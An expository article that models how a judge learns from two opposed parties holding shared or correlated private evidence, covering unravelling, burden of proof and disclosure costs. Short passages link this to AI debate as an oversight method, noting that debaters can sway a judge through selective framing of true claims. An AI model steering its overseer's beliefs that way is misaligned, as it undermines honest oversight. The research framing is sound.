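# What a judge learns from two opposed parties who share private evidence

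## Two parties, one judge and shared evidence

In many disputes, the decision maker knows less about the facts than the parties do. Common-law courts handle this by letting each side gather and present its own case. Since the 1980s, economists have modelled this arrangement as a game in which self-interested parties know something the decision maker does not. Since 2018, AI researchers have worked on a version in which the two parties are AI systems. All these settings raise the question of whether the decision maker learns more from two opposed parties than from a single source, which is harder to answer when the two parties know largely the same things.

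Suppose a buyer sues a year after purchasing a house, claiming that the foundation was already cracked on the day of the sale. The seller says it was sound. Both have read a report by an inspector who examined the foundation before the sale, but the judge has not. Whether the foundation was cracked or sound is the *state*, and the judge wants the decision to match it. The buyer and seller are *advocates*, people who each want a particular decision whatever the state is. The buyer wants damages even if the foundation was sound, and the seller wants the claim dismissed even if it was cracked. *Private evidence* is information about the state that a party has and the judge does not. Here, both advocates have the same private evidence, the inspector's report. The *judge* can also be an arbitrator, a regulator or a computer program, as long as it decides after hearing the parties and does not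 have their evidence.

Suppose the judge starts out thinking "cracked" and "sound" equally likely, and inspectors of this kind are right four times in five, whichever is true. A judge who read the report would then be 80 per cent confident in its finding.

### Independent, correlated and shared evidence

Now suppose instead that each side had hired its own inspector. Write ω for the state, x for the finding in the seller's hands and y for the finding in the buyer's. The joint distribution of x and y given ω lists, for each state, the probability of every pair of findings. The evidence is *independent* when each of those probabilities is a simple product:

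P(x, y | ω) = P(x | ω) × P(y | ω)

Even when x and y are independent in this sense, x still helps predict y. A seller whose inspector found a crack should put the chance that the buyer's inspector found one at 68 per cent, up from 50, because a real crack tends to turn up in both inspections. The state is the only link between the two findings. If there is another link, say because one inspector copied the other's measurements, the product rule fails and the evidence is *correlated*. *Shared* evidence is the limiting case, in which x and y are always identical, so P(x ≠ y | ω) = 0.

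The table gives the joint distribution for a foundation that was cracked. In the middle row, the buyer's inspector copies the other inspector's finding half the time and takes a new measurement the other half.

| Evidence | Both findings "cracked" | Findings differ | Both findings "sound" | Correct belief in a crack after two "cracked" findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 32% | 4% | 94% |
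| Correlated | 72% | 16% | 12% | 86% |
| Shared | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Each finding is right 80 per cent of the time in every row. The rows differ only in how the findings are linked, which determines how much weight agreement deserves. If two honest witnesses have read the same report and both tell the judge that the inspector found a crack, the judge should be only 80 per cent confident that the foundation is cracked. Once the judge knows the finding, the second witness's account adds no evidence, because it would be the same whether the foundation was cracked or sound. A judge who becomes 94 per cent confident has counted one source twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a media owner who exploits this mistake across several outlets, even though readers correctly understand how informative each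 outlet is by itself.

Adding witnesses who share the same evidence does not help either. If a hundred honest people read the inspection report and vote on what it shows, they are right exactly when the inspector was. Three independent inspectors voting by majority would be right in about 90 per cent of cases, and under Condorcet's classical jury theorem the majority of a large jury is almost certainly right. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that the theorem requires the state itself to be the latest common cause of the votes. They argue that in a courtroom the latest common cause is the body of evidence that all the jurors observed.

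A second reader gives the judge a way to notice lies. Honest parties who read the same document will always report the same contents, so a contradiction proves that somebody is lying, though not who. It would not prove this if each party had made a separate inspection, because honest findings would then differ in 32 per cent of cases. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) builds a model on this way of noticing lies, but its main result concerns two experts with identical interests. A judge already expects a buyer and a seller to contradict each other, and so learns little when they do.

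Whether one party has evidence can also be correlated with whether the other does. *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* (Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2017) models this with experts who each either know the state or know nothing. Each is informed with probability α, and both are informed with probability α² + ρ, where ρ measures the correlation. If a buyer and a seller each have a 60 per cent chance of obtaining a report, independently of each other, both have it in 36 per cent of cases and neither has it in 16 per cent. If the only copy is in a filing cabinet that either both or neither can open, ρ is 0.24, so both have the report in 60 per cent of cases and neither has it in 40 per cent.

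According to *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), most formal work on disclosure by several parties assumes that the informed parties have identical information. The paper itself assumes that their signals are independent given the state. A result proved under one assumption need not hold under the other, but the judge in these models knows which one applies. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) instead considers a chief executive who hears two truthful experts without knowing the joint distribution behind their advice, and so cannot tell how much weight to give their agreement.

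### Verifiable evidence and cheap talk

Evidence is *verifiable* when a party can withhold it but cannot forge it. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, mention a seller's audited statements as an example. In their model, a party may send any true message about what it knows, from the exact fact to a statement so broad that it rules out nothing. A seller whose report records a crack six millimetres wide may hand over that page, prove only that the crack is under ten millimetres, or hand over nothing, but cannot prove that the crack is under three millimetres.

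In the model of Kartik and colleagues, the parties likewise "cannot lie but can conceal". The economists justify this assumption by the heavy penalties a party would face for a false report. A party can prove that it has a piece of evidence but cannot prove that it has none, so the judge cannot tell a seller who never saw a report from one who burned it.

*Cheap talk* consists of claims that a speaker can make without effort or penalty and that the judge cannot check. "The inspector told me on the phone that it was fine" is cheap talk. Such a claim can inform the judge only if the speaker has a reason to make it when it is true and not when it is false. An advocate has no such reason of his own, because he wants the same decision whether the claim is true or false. Kartik and colleagues note that allowing cheap talk in their model would not change their results, because the decision maker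 would ignore it.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

Under an *adversarial procedure*, the parties gather and present the evidence, and the judge decides based on what they present. The judge may exclude evidence but does not look for more. In the house dispute, the buyer's lawyer might call the inspector as a witness, and the seller's lawyer would cross-examine him. If neither side presented the inspector's report, the judge would decide without it. Because a case can end without decisive evidence, the procedure needs a *burden of proof*, a rule that fixes which party loses when that happens. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, attributes the strength of the adversarial procedure to the skilful placing of this burden.

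Under an *inquisitorial procedure*, the judge or a neutral investigator gathers the evidence. The judge would question the inspector directly, perhaps send a new one to the house, and order both sides to hand over the report. The parties can answer questions and object, but they do not control what the judge looks at. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) describes a choice between the parties' better information and an idealised investigator's neutrality, and in its model neither regime dominates the other. Many legal systems mix the two.

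### Two measures of what the judge learns

After hearing the evidence, a judge forms a belief, the probability b that the foundation was cracked, and then makes a decision. One can score either the belief or the decision.

The *probability of a wrong decision* measures how reliable the verdict is. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the judge finds for the buyer when b is above one half, and the chance of error is the smaller of b and 1 − b, averaged over everything the judge might hear. The *mean squared error* measures how accurate the belief b is. It is the average squared difference between b and the true value, which is 1 if the foundation is cracked and 0 if it is sound. Before hearing anyone, the judge in the house dispute has a 50 per cent chance of error and a mean squared error of 0.25. After the judge reads the report, the chance of error falls to 20 per cent and the mean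 squared error falls to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

If the judge receives two independent inspection reports instead of one, the reports agree in 68 per cent of cases, and the judge's belief in their common finding is 94 per cent. In the other 32 per cent they disagree, which returns the judge to even odds, and any decision is wrong half the time. The overall chance of error is 0.68 × 0.06 + 0.32 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, the same as with one report. The mean squared error, however, falls from 0.16 to about 0.12. The second report helps the judge distinguish clear cases from unclear ones, but it does not increase the share decided correctly.

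The value of that improvement depends on how the judge uses the belief. It helps if damages scale with the probability of a crack, or if the law requires 90 per cent certainty, which the judge can reach with two agreeing reports but never with one. The squared error also captures harm that doesn't show up in the rate of wrong verdicts. A judge who hears two readers of a single report and mistakes them for independent sources still errs in 20 per cent of cases, but the mean squared error rises to 0.18, worse than with one reader.

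The literature uses both scales. Kartik and colleagues need only the decision maker's belief for much of their analysis, and add an action when they consider welfare. Experiments on AI systems mostly count correct answers, so they may miss an improvement in the judge's belief when accuracy doesn't rise.

### What "one reporter" can mean

Whether two parties beat one depends heavily on who the one is.

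An *honest reporter* tells the judge everything it knows. If an honest reporter has read the inspection report, the judge's chance of error is 20 per cent. As long as the judge can follow what the honest reporter says, two advocates who have only the same report can at best match this. This is a demanding benchmark, and in most disputes no honest reporter is available.

With a *single advocate*, either the seller or the buyer, the judge may do as well as with the honest reporter, may learn nothing and stay at 50 per cent, or may end up somewhere in between. The result depends on whether the evidence is verifiable and how the judge interprets silence. It is much easier for two advocates to improve on a single advocate than on the honest reporter.

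A *neutral investigator* wants the right decision but has to find evidence, and may find less than the parties already hold. Shin assumes an arbitrator who is on average as well informed as the two parties, and still finds the adversarial procedure strictly better. This does not contradict the arithmetic for the honest reporter, because Shin's arbitrator has his own evidence rather than the parties' evidence. Bhattacharya and colleagues instead compare two opposed experts with two experts on the same side.

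The AI experiments have their own versions of these arrangements. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model. In *consultancy*, which corresponds to the single advocate, one AI system argues for one answer before the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the consultant argued for the true statement in some runs and for the false one in others. If debate outperforms such a consultant, that result would not show how debate compares with an honest reporter. Both debaters were *copies*, instances of one model with the same weights.

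### What a second party can add

A second party may bring *new evidence*. For example, the buyer may have photographs of the basement that the seller has never seen. How much the judge gains from such evidence depends on the joint distribution. When the evidence is fully shared, this gain is zero because the buyer has no evidence that the seller lacks.

The second party may also create an *incentive to disclose*. A seller gains little by keeping quiet about the crack if the buyer has the same page and will produce it. This can work even when the parties share all their evidence, because it depends on their wanting different things shown. But Kartik and colleagues find that when producing evidence is costly, adding a party can leave the decision maker worse off, even if the new party's interests oppose those of the party already there.

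Finally, the second party can provide a *check on arguments*. Suppose nothing is hidden and the judge has the whole report, which contains sixty pages of load calculations. The seller's engineer claims that the calculations show the crack to be harmless, and the judge cannot tell whether they do. The buyer's engineer points to one line where the calculation omits the weight of the upper floor, and the judge can look at that line. AI debate is meant for this kind of situation, which Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe as a resource-limited verifier facing claims that it cannot reliably evaluate unaided. They add that even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can influence what the judge believes about other matters by choosing which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

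## Verifiable evidence: scepticism, silence and the burden of proof

When nobody can forge evidence, a judge may need only one party. A single advocate will sometimes disclose all his evidence, even what hurts his case, because the judge would infer something worse from his silence. Economists call this *unravelling*. It depends on the judge knowing that the advocate has the evidence, and much of the theory of adversarial procedure concerns what happens when the judge does not know whether he has it.

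### Why one advocate may disclose everything

Suppose the inspector's report gives the width of the crack in whole millimetres, from 0 for a sound foundation up to 10, and the judge thinks every width equally likely. Damages rise in proportion to the width the judge expects. Only the seller appears in court, and the judge knows the seller has the report. The seller can hand it over or keep quiet, but cannot alter it.

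If the judge drew no conclusion from silence, a silent seller would pay for a 5 mm crack, which is the average. A seller whose report shows 4 mm or less would do better by handing it over. Only sellers with 5 mm or more would then stay silent, and their average is 7.5 mm, so the judge should charge a silent seller for 7.5 mm. Sellers with 5, 6 or 7 mm now prefer to disclose as well, which raises the average among the silent to 9 mm. Sellers with 8 mm disclose next, then those with 9 mm. Only a seller with a 10 mm crack has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the judge can infer from silence that the crack is 10 mm.

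Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version of this for a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product of unknown quality θ. He may report them exactly, vaguely or not at all, but never falsely, and he earns more the more the buyer purchases. Write x for the data he actually has and r(x) for the report he chooses to make. Since he could always have reported x itself, his chosen report must leave the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product:

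E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x], for every x

Averaged over all the data the salesman might have had, both sides equal the buyer's original expectation of θ. Since one side is never below the other, the two must be equal in every case, so the salesman never hides anything that matters to the purchase. Sanford Grossman reached essentially the same result at about the same time, in work on warranties.

The proof requires the buyer to respond to what the salesman shows. If the buyer could commit in advance to ignoring every report, the salesman would have no reason to make an informative one. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report.

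He also points out that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which is an unusual power. The buyer must also be able to take in all of the data. In a second version of the model, the buyer can absorb only k of the salesman's N observations, and in one equilibrium the salesman shows the k most favourable. The buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown, but does not learn what they are. A judge with time for only five of the seller's sixty photographs would be in the same position.

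### A naive judge and two opposed advocates

Unravelling also requires a judge who is sceptical enough to treat silence as bad news. In the earlier example, the report records "cracked" or "sound" and is right in 80 per cent of cases. A sceptical judge who hears only the seller learns what the report contains and errs in 20 per cent of cases, as with an honest reporter. A naive judge draws no conclusion from silence and tosses a coin after hearing nothing. The seller discloses a favourable report and hides an unfavourable one, so the naive judge errs 20 per cent of the time when the report is favourable and 50 per cent of the time when it is unfavourable. Each kind of report occurs in half of cases, which makes the overall error rate 35 per cent.

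When the buyer, who has the same report, can also present it, the naive judge's error falls to 20 per cent. The seller produces the report when it shows a sound foundation and the buyer produces it when it shows a crack, so the judge never has to interpret silence.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a decision maker who is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition between the parties. For other decision makers, competition is not generally sufficient, but it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as they are here. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, full revelation is the only equilibrium if in every state some party wants that state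 known.

A dispute about the size of an award meets the condition when both sides have all the evidence. The buyer gains by proving the true width of the crack if the judge is about to award too little, and the seller gains by proving it if the judge is about to award too much. Demougin and Fluet (2007) apply the same reasoning to litigation in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*. They regard the court's problem as straightforward when both litigants are known to have all the verifiable evidence and submitting it costs little compared with the stakes.

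The condition fails if both parties would gain from the same mistake. Suppose an insurer, who is not in court, must pay for any crack that opened after the sale, while the seller must pay for an older one. The seller would rather the insurer paid, and so would the buyer if he doubts that the seller has the money. If the report records a crack before the sale, neither of them wants the judge to see it, and a naive judge may well make the insurer pay. A sceptical judge who knows that they have the report can still work out what it contains. Having opposed parties in court does not help a naive judge unless they also want different findings on the fact in question.

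Parties with opposed interests may both stay silent if each controls only evidence that it gains by withholding. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which two drug companies each decide whether to reveal results about their own drug before anyone knows them. Each drug has a 20 per cent chance of working well for a given consumer. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well. If neither company discloses, each sells to 25 per cent of consumers. If only one discloses, it sells to 20 per cent and its rival to 40 per cent. If both disclose, each sells to 34 per cent. Each company therefore does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and consumers learn nothing. If each company could also reveal results about its rival's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium. Shared evidence removes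 this obstacle in a courtroom, because the party that wants a document shown has a copy.

### When silence is ambiguous

A judge often does not know whether a party has any evidence to withhold. Kartik and colleagues attribute the standard model of this to a 1985 paper by Dye, in which a party is informed only with some probability and cannot prove that he is uninformed. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994), an arbitrator must set compensation without being able to verify how much the disputants know, so the unravelling argument "has no force".

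A model with two states shows how much this matters. The foundation was equally likely to be cracked or sound. The buyer (the plaintiff) has conclusive proof of the truth with probability p, and the seller (the defendant) has it with probability q. Otherwise each has no evidence. Each party discloses his proof if and only if it favours him.

If the seller is the only party, he is always silent when the foundation was cracked and silent with probability 1 − q when it was sound. After hearing nothing, the judge should put the probability of a crack at 1/(2 − q). That is 62.5 per cent when q is 0.4 and 83 per cent when q is 0.8. The judge can be certain only when q is 1, which restores full unravelling.

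With both parties in court, mutual silence can arise in two ways. If the foundation was cracked, the seller would not speak anyway, so mutual silence means that the buyer had no proof, which has probability 1 − p. If it was sound, mutual silence means that the seller had no proof, which has probability 1 − q. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief in a crack after mutual silence is

b = (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + (1 − q)]

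When p is greater than q, b is below one half and the judge should find for the seller. The buyer was more likely than the seller to have proof of facts in his own favour, so the absence of proof counts more heavily against him. The better-informed side should therefore bear the burden of proof. The formula does not depend on any correlation between the two parties' being informed, because in each state only one of them would speak.

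If p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, the judge hears nothing in 40 per cent of cases and then believes in a crack with probability 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. The judge therefore finds for the seller after silence, which is wrong only when the foundation was cracked and the buyer had no proof. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent. A neutral investigator who finds proof with the average probability, 0.6, has to guess in the remaining 40 per cent of cases and so errs in 20 per cent of all cases. In general, the chance of error is (1 − max(p, q))/2 with two advocates and (1 − (p + q)/2)/2 with the investigator.

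The table compares several cases with the same average. Its last column gives the error for an honest reporter who has everything the two parties have between them, assuming the parties obtain proof independently.

| p (buyer) | q (seller) | Belief in a crack after mutual silence | Error with two advocates | Error with the average investigator | Error with the honest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
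| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 25% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 15% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 8% |

The advantage over the investigator shrinks as p and q get closer and disappears when they are equal. In the bottom row, at least one party has proof in 84 per cent of cases, but the judge does no better than with one investigator who finds proof in 60 per cent, because each advocate withholds proof that hurts his own case.

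The second party also contributes less to the gain in the upper rows than one might expect. If the judge heard only the buyer, with p = 0.8, and found for the seller whenever the buyer was silent, the error would again be 10 per cent. Hearing the seller too lowers the mean squared error of the judge's belief from 0.083 to 0.075, but it changes no verdict, since the seller already wins when nobody speaks.

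Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2011), in *Strategic Information Revelation when Experts Compete to Influence*, find that a judge may do better with experts who share the same extreme agenda than with opposed experts. They also find that raising an expert's chance of being informed can leave the judge worse off. The second result cannot occur in the two-state model, but the first is easy to reproduce by replacing the buyer with a second advocate for the seller. The two advocates have independent chances of 0.8 and 0.4 of holding proof, so if the foundation was sound, at least one of them can prove it in 88 per cent of cases. The judge finds for the buyer after silence and errs in only 6 per cent of cases, as with the honest reporter. This works only if the judge is sceptical. A naive judge who tosses a coin after silence errs in 28 per cent of cases with two allies and in 20 per cent with two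 opponents.

### Who should bear the burden

The rule for placing the burden requires the judge to know which side is better informed. If the judge in the example mistakenly puts the burden on the seller, so that the buyer wins when both sides stay silent, the error rises to 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. The error is 20 per cent with the investigator and 10 per cent with the burden placed correctly.

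In civil litigation the plaintiff usually bears the burden of proof, though Demougin and Fluet note that statute or case law sometimes requires the defendant to prove that he was not negligent. In their model both sides have some basic evidence, and each may also have access to a further file. They ask which rules would best encourage potential defendants to take care, rather than which would minimise wrong verdicts, but the court has the same difficulty interpreting silence.

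They find that a court's presumption can justify itself. Suppose a patient with limited evidence of negligence sues a physician. If the court presumes negligence on that evidence, a careful physician has good reason to produce records that clear him, so the court is right to suspect carelessness when he produces none. If the court instead presumes that the physician was careful, he will not spend money on producing records even if they would clear him. His silence then means little, and the court is right to find the patient's evidence insufficient. Patients with limited evidence anticipate this and do not sue. Both outcomes are equilibria under the usual civil standard, by which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. A rule that places the burden on the physician can move everyone to the first equilibrium, which is the better one. A more active judge can do the same by announcing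 during the proceedings how the case will end if nobody produces anything further.

### Shin's stronger claim

In 1998, Shin found that the adversarial procedure is strictly superior, which he attributes to the placing of the burden of proof. This is stronger than the result in the two-state model, where the procedures tie when p equals q.

In a December 1996 version of the paper, Shin traces the advantage to increasing marginal returns. Under the adversarial procedure, each further improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, but this is not true of the arbitrator's own information under the inquisitorial procedure. The two-state model has a crude version of this. If the seller's chance of having proof is fixed at 0.4, raising the buyer's chance from 0 to 0.4 leaves the error at 30 per cent, because the seller still bears the burden and the buyer's proof changes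 no verdicts. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the error from 30 to 10 per cent. For an investigator, each step cuts the error by 20 percentage points, from 50 to 30 per cent and then from 30 to 10.

Increasing returns make it better to have one well-informed party and one poorly informed party than two moderately informed ones. They also suggest how a tie could become a strict advantage. Suppose that in half of all disputes the buyer has proof with probability 0.8 and the seller with probability 0.4, that these chances are reversed in the other half, and that the judge can tell which kind of dispute it is. Each side then has proof in 60 per cent of cases overall, but the judge errs in 10 per cent of cases rather than 20. This example differs from Shin's proof but relies on the same two ingredients, increasing returns and a burden of proof that the judge can move.

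Later authors describe Shin's model in ways that seem to conflict. Gentzkow and Kamenica say that each advocate receives an independent draw of a signal, while the investigator receives only one draw. Kartik and colleagues list the same paper among those in which informed parties have identical information. Both descriptions can be right if each party becomes informed independently but all informed parties know the same fact, as in the two-state model. Either way, the advocates have two chances to learn something and the investigator has one, so the investigator has less information than the advocates have together.

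Shin's result requires a judge who draws the right inference from silence, and Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, tested whether people do. They compared decisions under adversarial and inquisitorial procedures when the proceedings had failed to bring out the decisive facts. Shin's theory predicts that decision makers will respond to such a failure in systematically different ways under the two procedures. The decision makers in the experiment did not follow the reasoning he had supposed, though those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial one to favour dividing the amount at stake equally.

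Equal division is a sensible response to silence when both sides were equally likely to have proof. Otherwise it ignores the information in the silence. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, a judge who splits the stake after every mutual silence gives half of it to the wrong party in 40 per cent of cases, an average loss of 20 per cent of the stake to the wrong side. An investigator who finds proof 60 per cent of the time and splits the stake otherwise does equally well. The whole advantage of the adversarial procedure in this example therefore comes from how the judge responds to silence, and Block and Parker's decision makers did not respond to it as Shin expected.

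### When disclosure costs something

The models discussed so far assume that producing evidence is free. In practice, a party may have to pay an engineer to certify the damage or a lawyer to prepare the documents. Emons and Fluet (2016), in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, study two opposed parties who both know the truth and can prove it, but only at a cost. The judge knows that both parties have the same evidence. Without the cost, the judge would learn the whole truth.

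Let x be the cost of repairing the foundation as a share of the price of the house. The judge wants the award to be as close to x as possible, the buyer wants it high and the seller wants it low. Presenting the evidence costs either party c, and the judge will award y\* if neither presents it. The seller pays to prove x only if x + c is less than y\*, and the buyer does so only if x − c is greater than y\*. Neither presents the evidence when x lies between y\* − c and y\* + c. If c is 0.1 and y\* is 0.5, the judge hears nothing about any repair costing between 40 and 60 per cent of the price.

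If every value of x is equally likely and the parties have the same known cost, the judge gains nothing from the second party. With the seller alone, the award after silence is 1 − c, or 0.9, and the seller stays silent when x is above 0.8. The range of silence has moved to the top of the scale but is as wide as before.

When some values of x are more common than others, it matters which values the parties leave unproven. In one of Emons and Fluet's examples, small repairs are common: half of all cases involve less than a quarter of the price, and c is again 0.1 for both sides. If the judge hears both parties, the award after silence is only 0.05. The seller never pays to present evidence that would lower it, and the buyer speaks only when x is above 0.15, so the judge receives no evidence in about 39 per cent of cases. If the judge refuses to hear the buyer, the award after silence rises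 to about 0.90. The seller then proves every repair below about 0.80, and only about 11 per cent of cases end in silence. The mean squared error drops by about half, from 0.00077 to 0.00037. Excluding the buyer helps him here because it puts the burden of proof on the seller.

Hearing a second party can make the award less accurate even when he can usually present evidence at no cost. Suppose all values of x are again equally likely, and the seller's cost is 0.2. The buyer can present evidence at no cost with probability 0.75, and otherwise cannot afford to present it at all. If the judge hears only the seller, the award after silence is 0.8 and the mean squared error is 0.0053. If the judge also hears the buyer, she takes silence as a sign that he had little worth proving, and the award after silence falls to 0.6. The seller now pays less if he stays silent, so he stops proving repairs between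 0.4 and 0.6, and the mean squared error rises to 0.0080. In this example Emons and Fluet find that the judge does better without the buyer unless his chance of presenting evidence at no cost exceeds about 98.7 per cent.

The judge in these examples cannot commit in advance to an award that differs from what the evidence suggests. If all values are equally likely and the parties' costs are equal, a judge who could commit would promise an award of 0 or 1 after silence. This would place the burden of proof entirely on one party and halve the range of values over which the parties stay silent. Refusing to hear a party is a rough substitute for this commitment.

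Kartik and colleagues explain why a second party can discourage the first from disclosing, in a model where the parties' evidence is independent given the state. A seller who is indifferent between paying to disclose his evidence and staying silent must believe that the truth is better for him than what the judge will infer from his silence, since otherwise he would not consider paying. He also expects any evidence from the buyer to move the judge, on average, towards what he believes. Silence therefore hurts him less when the buyer may present evidence, so he discloses less.

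The effect reverses when concealment, rather than disclosure, costs money. In January 2015, for example, the American road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A seller who faces such a penalty and is indifferent between disclosing and concealing knows that the truth is worse than his silence suggests. He expects the buyer's evidence to hurt him, so he discloses more than he would without the buyer. When neither disclosure nor concealment has a cost, the buyer's presence doesn't change what the seller discloses.

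## How correlation between the parties' evidence changes what the judge learns

Two opposed parties who share the same evidence can bring all of it to the judge, but if each has separate evidence, much of what they know never reaches the judge. The two-state model shows why if we assume that each party has conclusive proof of the truth with probability 0.6.

The probability that neither party has proof, s, is 0.4 if the evidence is shared, as with the report in the filing cabinet. It is 0.16 if the evidence is independent, with each party searching a separate archive.

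With two honest reporters, the judge has no proof with probability s and then has to guess, so the chance of error is s/2 and the mean squared error is s/4. Two advocates for the seller are equivalent to a single seller who lacks proof with probability s. If they are silent, the judge puts the probability of a crack at 1/(1 + s) and finds for the buyer. The chance of error is again s/2, but the mean squared error is s/(2(1 + s)), which is more than s/4.

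With a buyer and a seller, the judge errs in 20 per cent of all cases, however the parties got their evidence. The value of s does not affect this rate, because only the party that the truth favours would show proof, and that party lacks it with probability 0.4 in either state.

| The judge hears | Wrong decisions, shared evidence | Mean squared error, shared evidence | Wrong decisions, independent evidence | Mean squared error, independent evidence |
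|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest reporter | 20% | 0.100 | 20% | 0.100 |
| One advocate | 20% | 0.143 | 20% | 0.143 |
| Two opposed advocates | 20% | 0.100 | 20% | 0.100 |
| Two advocates for the same side | 20% | 0.143 | 8% | 0.069 |
| Two honest reporters | 20% | 0.100 | 8% | 0.040 |

These figures follow from the assumptions above, not from an experiment. When the parties share evidence, adding an opponent makes the judge's belief as accurate as an honest reporter would make it, because each party will produce any proof that favours it. The opponent again changes no verdicts, but the judge can now distinguish a seller who is hiding proof of a crack from one who has no proof.

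With independent evidence, the opponent still does not increase the number of correct verdicts, although the parties have more evidence between them. In 24 per cent of disputes, only the party hurt by the proof has it, and that party hides it. The judge guesses wrongly in half of these cases, which accounts for the whole gap between 20 and 8 per cent.

### What the comparison depends on

With two advocates for the same side, the error rate is 8 per cent only if the judge is sceptical. A naive judge who tosses a coin after silence would err in 29 per cent of cases with two independent sellers and 35 per cent with two sellers who share a file, but still only 20 per cent with a buyer and a seller.

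A judge who hears opponents also needs to know less about where their evidence came from. If two sellers stay silent, the judge should put the probability of a crack at 71 per cent if they shared a file and 86 per cent if they searched separately. A judge who must be 80 per cent sure before awarding damages would have to know which they did. If a buyer and a seller stay silent, the probability is 50 per cent in both cases, as long as the two were equally likely to have proof.

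The loss with independent evidence also depends on neither party being able to see the other's archive. If a court makes the parties exchange everything they find before the trial, each has proof with probability 0.84, and two opposed advocates do as well as two honest reporters, with an error of 8 per cent and a mean squared error of 0.04. The court needs some way to enforce the exchange, because a party has to give his opponent the documents he would hide from the judge.

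Finally, the parties in this model can withhold evidence but cannot distort it. Emons and Fluet (2020), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, study parties who can do so. When the evidence strongly favours one side, that side testifies but distorts the evidence. When the evidence is close to what the judge already expected, neither side testifies. The judge may therefore not learn what the evidence shows, even when both parties have it.

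### Opposed or like-minded experts

The table compares two extremes, and Bhattacharya and colleagues study the cases in between. In their main model, the judge's decision can take a range of values, such as the share of the house price that a repair will cost. Each expert either knows the true cost or knows nothing. Each also wants the award to be either as low or as high as possible. The judge's loss grows with the distance between the award and the true cost. If neither expert reveals the cost, the judge makes a default award.

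An expert on the seller's side reveals costs below the default award, and one on the buyer's side reveals costs above it. With one expert on each side, the judge learns every cost with the same probability, α, the chance that a given expert is informed. With two experts on the seller's side, the judge learns costs below the default whenever at least one expert is informed, and never learns costs above it. But the judge is more suspicious when two experts on the seller's side are silent and so sets a higher default, which leaves fewer costs above it.

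Suppose every cost between zero and the full price is equally likely, the judge's loss is the squared error, and α is 0.6. With opposed experts, the default award is 0.50 and the mean squared error is 0.033. With two independent experts on the seller's side, the default rises to 0.71 and the mean squared error falls to 0.027. If the seller's two experts share their sources, so that both are informed or neither is, the default is 0.61 and the mean squared error is 0.050, much worse than with opposed experts.

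Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that for any α strictly between 0 and 1, there is a threshold for ρ, their measure of the correlation between one expert's being informed and the other's. Opposed experts are better when ρ is above the threshold, and like-minded experts are better when it is below. This is because correlation makes the second like-minded expert redundant but doesn't reduce the value of opposed experts, who never report the same facts. In the example just given, the threshold is about 0.054, and ρ can go as high as 0.24.

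In the two-state model, if the judge cares about the mean squared error, the threshold is

ρ\* = α²(1 − α)/(1 + α)

which is 0.09 when α is 0.6. At that point, if one expert turns out to have no proof, there is a 37.5 per cent chance that the other has it, compared with 60 per cent if they are independent. If the judge cares only about the number of wrong decisions, the two-state model never favours opposed experts, who at best tie with like-minded ones when the evidence is fully shared.

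For independent experts, Bhattacharya and colleagues give two conditions that together make the like-minded panel better for every value of α. The first is that the distribution of the state is log-concave, which rules out a sharp spike in the middle combined with fat tails. The uniform and normal distributions both qualify. The second is that the judge's loss does not accelerate too quickly as errors grow. If v(z) is the loss from an error of size z, v″(z)/v′(z) must not increase with z. Squared error satisfies this.

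They also give two examples in which the result fails. In the first, the state has a three-quarters chance of lying within a distance δ of the middle of the scale, and otherwise may lie anywhere. With α at one half and squared-error loss, opposed experts are better if δ is below 0.135, because the default award then stays close to the middle whichever panel the judge hears. In the second, the judge's loss from an error z is exp(10z²) − 1, which rises steeply for large errors. Opposed experts are again better, but only slightly, with a loss of 1.06 against 1.07.

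With some positive correlation, whether like-minded or opposed experts are better also depends on how well informed they are. If α is close to 1, the first expert is almost certainly informed, so a like-minded second one has little to add. If α is close to 0, the second expert is rarely informed, and even a small ρ means that when he is, the first usually is too. Like-minded experts are therefore better only for intermediate values of α, from about 0.31 to 0.88 in the two-state model with ρ at 0.05.

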